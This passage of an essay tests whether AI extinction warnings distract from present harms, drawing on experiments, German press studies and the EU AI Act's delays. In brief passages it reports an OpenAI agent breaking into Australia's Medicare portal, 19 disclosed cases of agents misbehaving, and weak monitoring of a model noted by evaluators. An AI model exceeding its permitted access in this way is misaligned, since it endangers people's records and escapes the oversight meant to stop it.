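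### When a speaker's interest should lower trust

A company can profit from a warning that is true, as makers of smoke alarms do. Suppose a reader thinks a danger has a 10 per cent chance of being real, and that a company would be 90 per cent likely to warn of it if it were real and 30 per cent likely if it were not. A warning should then raise the reader's estimate to 25 per cent. If the company would be 90 per cent likely to warn either way, because fear is good for business, the warning is worthless as evidence and the estimate should stay at 10 per cent.

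A company's warning is evidence against a danger only if companies are less likely to warn when the danger is real. Kayser-Bril comes near to such an argument when he observes that even the nuclear industry, which knows about catastrophes, always played them down. By that reasoning, an industry that warns loudly of its risks does not believe in them. The idea is interesting, but one industry is thin evidence for it. In 1974 leading molecular biologists warned of the dangers of recombining DNA, their own most promising method, and called for a halt to certain experiments until they had agreed on safety rules. They meant the warning and, unlike the AI executives, stopped the experiments themselves, and their colleagues largely complied.

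That difference is a good reason for distrust. A speaker's interest should count heavily against a claim when the audience has only the speaker's word for it, when the proposed remedy suits the speaker, and when the speaker's conduct makes little sense if the words are sincere. The last condition applies to Altman's 2023 request for licences, given what OpenAI was then asking for in Brussels and what it later opposed in California. But his claim that future systems may be dangerous does not depend on his word, because the UK AI Security Institute has tested what GPT-6.2 Astra does to a computer network.

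The same rule applies even more strongly to reassurance, because a company gains more directly when people believe its product is safe. METR, the evaluation group that reviewed Anthropic's claim of low risk in October 2026, saw examples that the company had withheld from the public version. These examples suggested weaker monitoring than the published evidence did. Meta, Mistral and Andreessen also had money at stake when they dismissed the warnings, but German critics have examined their motives less often. In *Narrative der Weltbeglückung* (2023), Roberto Simanowski, a contributor to *Blätter*, was disturbed that OpenAI did not rule out enslavement by machines, and he took the company's words as an admission. He was partly right, since sellers seldom volunteer such things, but he was too trusting, because OpenAI had already learned that saying so did not harm sales.

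Without its executives, the May 2023 list still includes Hinton, Bengio and many university scientists. They have interests too. Bengio founded the non-profit laboratory LawZero in 2025 with about 30 million dollars, some of it from Tallinn and from Moskovitz's foundation, so it is fair to ask him the Naumann Foundation's question about donors. A reader may therefore trust his estimate of the odds a little less. But his argument that a capable system can adopt intermediate goals nobody intended would be no stronger or weaker if a critic of the industry had made it.

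## Testing whether extinction talk distracts, 2023 to 2026

Urs Gasser, Stefan Hügel and Rainer Rehak complained that extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms, but none offered figures. The distraction claim is easier to check than the other two because newspapers, foundations and parliaments leave records. Since 2023, researchers have checked parts of it, mostly with American and British data.

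### The argument, premise by premise

The claim that extinction talk distracts from AI's present risks spread through editorials and interviews before philosophers examined it closely. The best-known version is a June 2023 editorial in which *Nature* told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument from that editorial and similar texts. The group is not neutral, since Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the March 2023 letter.

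Their version of the argument has two premises. The first is that talk of extinction has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while asking to regulate themselves, helps companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to aim their bills at future systems. The second is that anything with these effects distracts from the harm AI does today. If both are true, talk of extinction distracts from that harm.

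For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would take anything away from efforts to address present harms. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to 25.2 billion dollars, but they find no evidence that the warnings caused this and think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about extinction. They also note that executives are prominent in many policy debates, and that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the risks.

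They see little sign that companies steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically false pictures in early 2024, the company's head called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Politicians also dealt with present problems. In the month when Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he signed several bills against deepfakes.

They also reject the second premise, because attention to one danger can raise attention to another. "Some distraction" remains possible. For example, someone worried about today's models may want developers to remove biased and abusive text from the training data, while someone worried about extinction may think that effort is wasted.

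Swoboda and colleagues show that critics made a causal claim without causal evidence. But they make the critics' argument easier to refute by including parts of the hype and interest claims in the distraction claim. Gasser never mentioned investment or self-regulation. He needed to assume only that readers and lawmakers have limited time and that the letter took up some of it, so he could accept nearly everything in the paper and keep his view. The paper's examples are also almost all American, and a lack of evidence for an effect is weak evidence against it when few people have looked.

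### What extinction headlines do to readers

One psychological version of the claim is that people who read about the end of humanity will care less about biased software. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists from Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

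Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate dangers, or its benefits. The control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not explain differences in the answers. Participants then rated whether AI is capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these are within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

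The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines in points on the rating scale. The figure in brackets is a p-value, roughly the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least that large. Researchers usually call an effect significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance.

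| What participants rated | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | +0.28 on a 1–5 scale (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 on a 1–5 scale (0.01); +0.31 on a 1–10 scale (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | +0.18 on a 1–5 scale (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 on a 1–5 scale (0.22); +0.14 on a 1–10 scale (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | – | +0.36 on a 1–10 scale (0.37) | +0.07 on a 1–10 scale (0.71) |
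| Impact of immediate risks | – | −0.42 on a 1–10 scale (0.051) | +0.11 on a 1–10 scale (0.67) |

The headlines made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. They did not make people think AI was less capable of causing immediate harm, and in February they made people think it was more capable. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

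In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, the only result that favours the distraction claim. It is the largest effect in the table and only just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The June study did not reproduce it, and June deserves more weight because it was larger and its participants rated every statement, while those in May rated one of each kind. But June included no Britons, and the article does not report British and American answers separately, so nationality could explain the difference. "No consistent evidence of distraction" would be a more accurate title.

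None of the participants was German, and each read five headlines only once. The control group had also lived through a year of extinction coverage, so the experiments tested only the effect of adding a little more. A greater difficulty is that topics did not have to compete for space or time in the experiments, whereas a newspaper article about superintelligence takes up a page and a week of a reporter's time that could go to other subjects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise chatbots, also concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individual minds but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. It contrasts them with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

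### Searches, grants and budgets

Swoboda and colleagues take much of their evidence on these other kinds of attention from a December 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Many of the forum's writers consider extinction through AI one of the world's most urgent problems, and the post's author, who works on AI governance, admitted being closer to their view than to that of their critics. The author also called each piece of evidence weak on its own.

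The post compares Google searches before and after the spring of 2023. Interest in most of the well-known critics and their organisations stayed level or rose. In its statistical model, a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure normally fluctuates) in searches about extinction risk was associated with a rise of 0.4 in searches for the linguist Emily Bender and of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, an American group that campaigns against biased software. Journalists who reported the warnings may have looked for somebody to contradict them. The same rise was associated with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. These figures are weak evidence at best, because the model assumes that only general interest in AI drives both kinds of search, which is unlikely.

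One finding relevant to FIfF is that searches for lethal autonomous weapons were half a standard deviation lower after the spring than before it, the largest fall of any topic on the list. This appears to fit Hans-Jörg Kreowski's suspicion that the warnings divert attention from real problems. However, the model does not show with any confidence that extinction talk caused any of the fall.

Funding is stronger evidence than searches. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League 570,000 dollars for five years in 2021 and 1.33 million for three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. Ford's support for Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about 330,000 to 550,000 dollars a year. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than 200 million dollars for work on present harms. Foundations plan grants months ahead, so these sums cannot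 show the warnings' long-term effect, but they rule out a sudden collapse in funding.

German public spending did not closely reflect either concern. In November 2023 the federal research ministry put its spending on AI in that legislative period at more than 1.6 billion euros. Its action plan aimed for better research, more computing power, more skilled staff and faster use in business. The British government did respond to the warnings with money, setting up a taskforce with 100 million pounds in 2023 that became its AI Safety Institute. Germany founded nothing comparable in 2023 or 2024. In February 2025 Commission President von der Leyen announced that the EU would mobilise 200 billion euros for AI, much of it from private investors and 20 billion of it for very large computing centres. If research on discrimination or data work gets too little money, spending of this kind is a more likely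 reason than spending on preventing extinction, which barely appears in these budgets.

### What German newspapers printed

German researchers have come closest to testing the claim by studying press coverage. In *Künstliche Intelligenz im medialen Diskurs*, Grittmann, Brink and Kann (2025) analysed 2,217 items on AI from nine newspapers, magazines and news sites to find out whether journalists left out social justice. The items date from December 2022 to November 2023, a period that includes both warnings. The Otto Brenner Stiftung, the research foundation of the metalworkers' union IG Metall, published the study.

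About 27 per cent of the items touched on it, including almost 45 per cent of those in the left-leaning *taz*. Most of these gave it a sentence or two. News from the AI industry, such as new products and changes of management, prompted 23.5 per cent of all items and 44 per cent of those at *tagesschau.de*. Companies and their heads made up 67 per cent of the actors the articles named, with OpenAI and Altman alone at almost 20 per cent. Trade unions made up 2 per cent, and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ), *Focus* and *tagesschau.de* named no non-governmental organisations.

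The researchers did not count how many items dealt with extinction. They read the 600 that raised questions of justice, 72 of them closely, and found loss of control and "extinction" mentioned alongside references to *Terminator*, *The Matrix* and Frankenstein. They apply the distraction claim to the German press, arguing that such stories replace today's power relations between people with imagined ones between people and machines, and so hide present inequality.

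The study also found that journalists often played the scenarios down, which weakens the case that extinction talk distracts. Its conclusion uses the term "Entdramatisierung" (de-dramatisation). In April 2023 the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* described both digital apocalypses and fantasies of saving the world as industry advertising, and in June *Die Zeit* printed the complaint that such fears make harm to marginalised people look less important. Readers of these articles saw the warning alongside the German critique of it.

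According to Grittmann and colleagues, journalists' habit of balance pushed inequality aside. Articles about lost jobs or discrimination regularly added that AI has great potential, often quoting a politician such as Robert Habeck or Saskia Esken. The team advised journalists to stop doing this, since the business pages already cover that potential at length. In this coverage, promises about AI compete with present harms for readers' concern, as critics in Weizenbaum's tradition have long said, while extinction warnings matter much less.

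Other counts are consistent with this. Meißner (2024), in *Risks and opportunities of 'generative A.I.'*, examined 560 articles published on German news sites up to April 2023. They mentioned opportunities more often than risks, and fake content was the most prominent risk. The sample ends a month after the March letter and before the May statement. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from English-language news in 27 countries. Social harms were the most common, followed by violations of laws and rights. Existential risks ranked fifth of six categories and made up 9 per cent of the effects in European outlets.

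Only environmental harm ranked lower, and a critic can fairly object to that order. The German sample also barely covered energy use or the working conditions of data labellers, but the space went to other present harms. In *Diversität in der Berichterstattung über die sozialen Folgen Künstlicher Intelligenz*, another article on the 600 items, Brink and Grittmann found that sexism and racism came up often and other inequalities seldom.

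None of these studies measures how the same newspapers covered present harms before ChatGPT, so they cannot show whether extinction talk displaced that coverage. They do show that extinction talk was a minor part of what the press reported.

### Von der Leyen's speech and the AI Act

Politicians had taken up the warnings by the autumn of 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, lists the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament among the places where they discussed the risk of extinction. On 13 September 2023, von der Leyen read out the one-sentence extinction warning from May in her annual State of the Union speech to the Parliament. AlgorithmWatch saw this as a success for the industry's lobbying.

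But she used the fear of extinction as a reason to pass a law that is mostly about present harms. Shortly before quoting the sentence, she had talked about disinformation, harmful content and threats to people's data, and had praised the EU's laws against them. Afterwards, she asked Parliament and governments to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible and proposed an international panel of experts on AI, modelled on the one for climate change. She also welcomed voluntary promises by American companies, but as a stopgap until the AI Act applied.

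The AI Act kept its older provisions after the extinction warnings of 2023. The Commission's 2021 draft had listed high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, marks exams, decides on credit or assists the police, and that list remained in the final law. In June 2023, two weeks after the one-sentence extinction warning of May, the European Parliament voted for a ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and for an assessment of effects on fundamental rights before certain high-risk systems go into use. Both are in the final law in some form. The law also gained duties for the most powerful general models, and these cover loss of control as well as discrimination.

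Distraction is most plausible, however, as a drain on negotiators' limited time. General-purpose models took up much of the last weeks of 2023. In the final talks, negotiators settled the rules for these models first and police use of face recognition last, after many hours without sleep, and the police obtained wide exceptions. But governments had wanted these exceptions for years, and the dispute over general-purpose models was mostly about French and German start-ups.

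The international AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023 is a clearer case. Three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects connected to extinction, and only one with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international bodies were better placed to handle the other harms. Environmental summits likewise concentrate on the climate and leave litter to town councils, as the forum post argued. Even so, subjects connected to extinction took up most of this summit's agenda.

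### Why the high-risk duties came late

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, and the new regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The postponed duties cover AI in employment, education, credit and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as machines, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

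The duties for general models, including those on catastrophic risks, have applied since August 2025, while the protection of job applicants and borrowers has been delayed by another sixteen months. At first sight, this is what the distraction claim predicts.

The reasons for the delay do not support that reading. One reason, according to *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* by Denmark's standards body, Danish Standards, is that the technical standards and guidelines companies were supposed to have before the duties began were not ready. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the British law firm Lewis Silkin, lists the aims as simplification, a lighter regulatory burden and fixing implementation problems. The regulation's title also includes the word "simplification".

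The companies and politicians who wanted to delay parts of the AI Act argued that it hurt Europe's competitiveness, and extinction played no part in their case. In a September 2024 report, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, had blamed overlapping digital rules for part of Europe's economic weakness. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and ASML, signed a letter asking for a two-year pause. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, who had mocked talk of AGI as religion, also signed it. That November, Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron called for a one-year delay.

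The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on high-risk systems. A defender of the distraction claim could argue that these guidelines fell behind because the Commission's AI Office was working on the code for general models, and staff records might show this. But lawmakers had set an earlier date for general models than for high-risk systems, and private standards bodies, not the AI Office, were writing the missing standards.

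The omnibus also strengthened parts of the AI Act. According to the American law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it adds new prohibited uses and gives the AI Office more enforcement power, and it makes it easier to process personal data to detect bias. Germany's critics of extinction talk had badly wanted the high-risk duties, which were delayed because of an argument about economic growth. Some signatories of the extinction warnings would have sided with these critics, since the Future of Life Institute had supported the AI Act.

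### A breach that belongs to both debates

All these tests rely on a distinction between present and future harms. Hoes and Gilardi found that their participants made this distinction, since answers about immediate and existential risks fell into separate groups. In practice the boundary is less firm. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues, on theoretical grounds, that the harm existing systems do to politics and society could make other existential risks worse, even without superintelligence.

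In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, but the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026).

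A breach of a health portal is a matter for data-protection officers and the kind of harm FIfF campaigns against. A company endangered people's records, and a government found out three months late. But the intruder was an AI agent that had gone where it should not have, which people until recently knew mainly from warnings like Bengio's. Investigators who want to protect patients and those who fear loss of control both have to find out why the agent did it and why nobody stopped it, so time spent on one inquiry is not lost to the other.

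The case is weak evidence about extinction itself, because the damage was so small. Research on why agents exceed their instructions also doesn't address many present harms, such as a data labeller in Nairobi earning two dollars an hour, or a fraud program singling out a Dutch family because of a second passport. The distinction no longer holds for the conduct of autonomous agents, but it does for harms like the ones on Rehak's list that come from how firms and authorities choose to use AI, and extinction talk could still draw attention away from them.

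### Lawsuits in a season of fear

Eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) that more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms are also under way. OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

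The states sued about a month after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, when public attention to extinction was higher than it had been for years. If that attention crowded out present harms, this was an unlikely time for lawsuits over suicide and bad medical advice. State lawyers must have begun preparing long before, and nobody knows whether as many states would have sued without the talk of extinction. But the suits suggest that warnings do not use up a single stock of attention. An attorney general's office has its own staff, laws and reasons to act, and a debate about superintelligence does not take its lawyers away from consumer protection. Distraction is more likely within one institution, such as a summit with four sessions or a parliament in its last week of negotiations.

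The suits also support part of what Gasser said in April 2023. He wanted governments to apply the instruments they already had, and the states did so. He did not foresee that they would do so during a much louder argument about extinction than the one that worried him.

### A position that does not have to choose

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take a position between those who expect superintelligence to remake society and those who defend the status quo. They regard AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, so they do not make the hype claim in Rehak's form. But they argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will determine the pace of AI's effects more than AI's abilities will. They also take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that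 this would lead to superintelligence.

They recommend reforming institutions and building societal resilience, the ability to absorb a failure or an attack and recover, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. A health service that notices an intrusion within hours and can work without the affected system is safer whether the intruder is a criminal, a faulty program or an AI agent pursuing an aim nobody gave it. Lawmakers can adopt such measures without first agreeing on how likely extinction is, which avoids much of the dispute over distraction.

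Resilience measures do not avoid every objection. Bengio worries about an AI system that would work against the people trying to recover, and defences built for accidents and ordinary crime may not be enough against it. Kreowski could reply that armed forces need prohibitions, because a population cannot make itself resilient to nuclear war. A health ministry with money for either better intrusion detection or a check of its software for discrimination still has to choose which to fund first.
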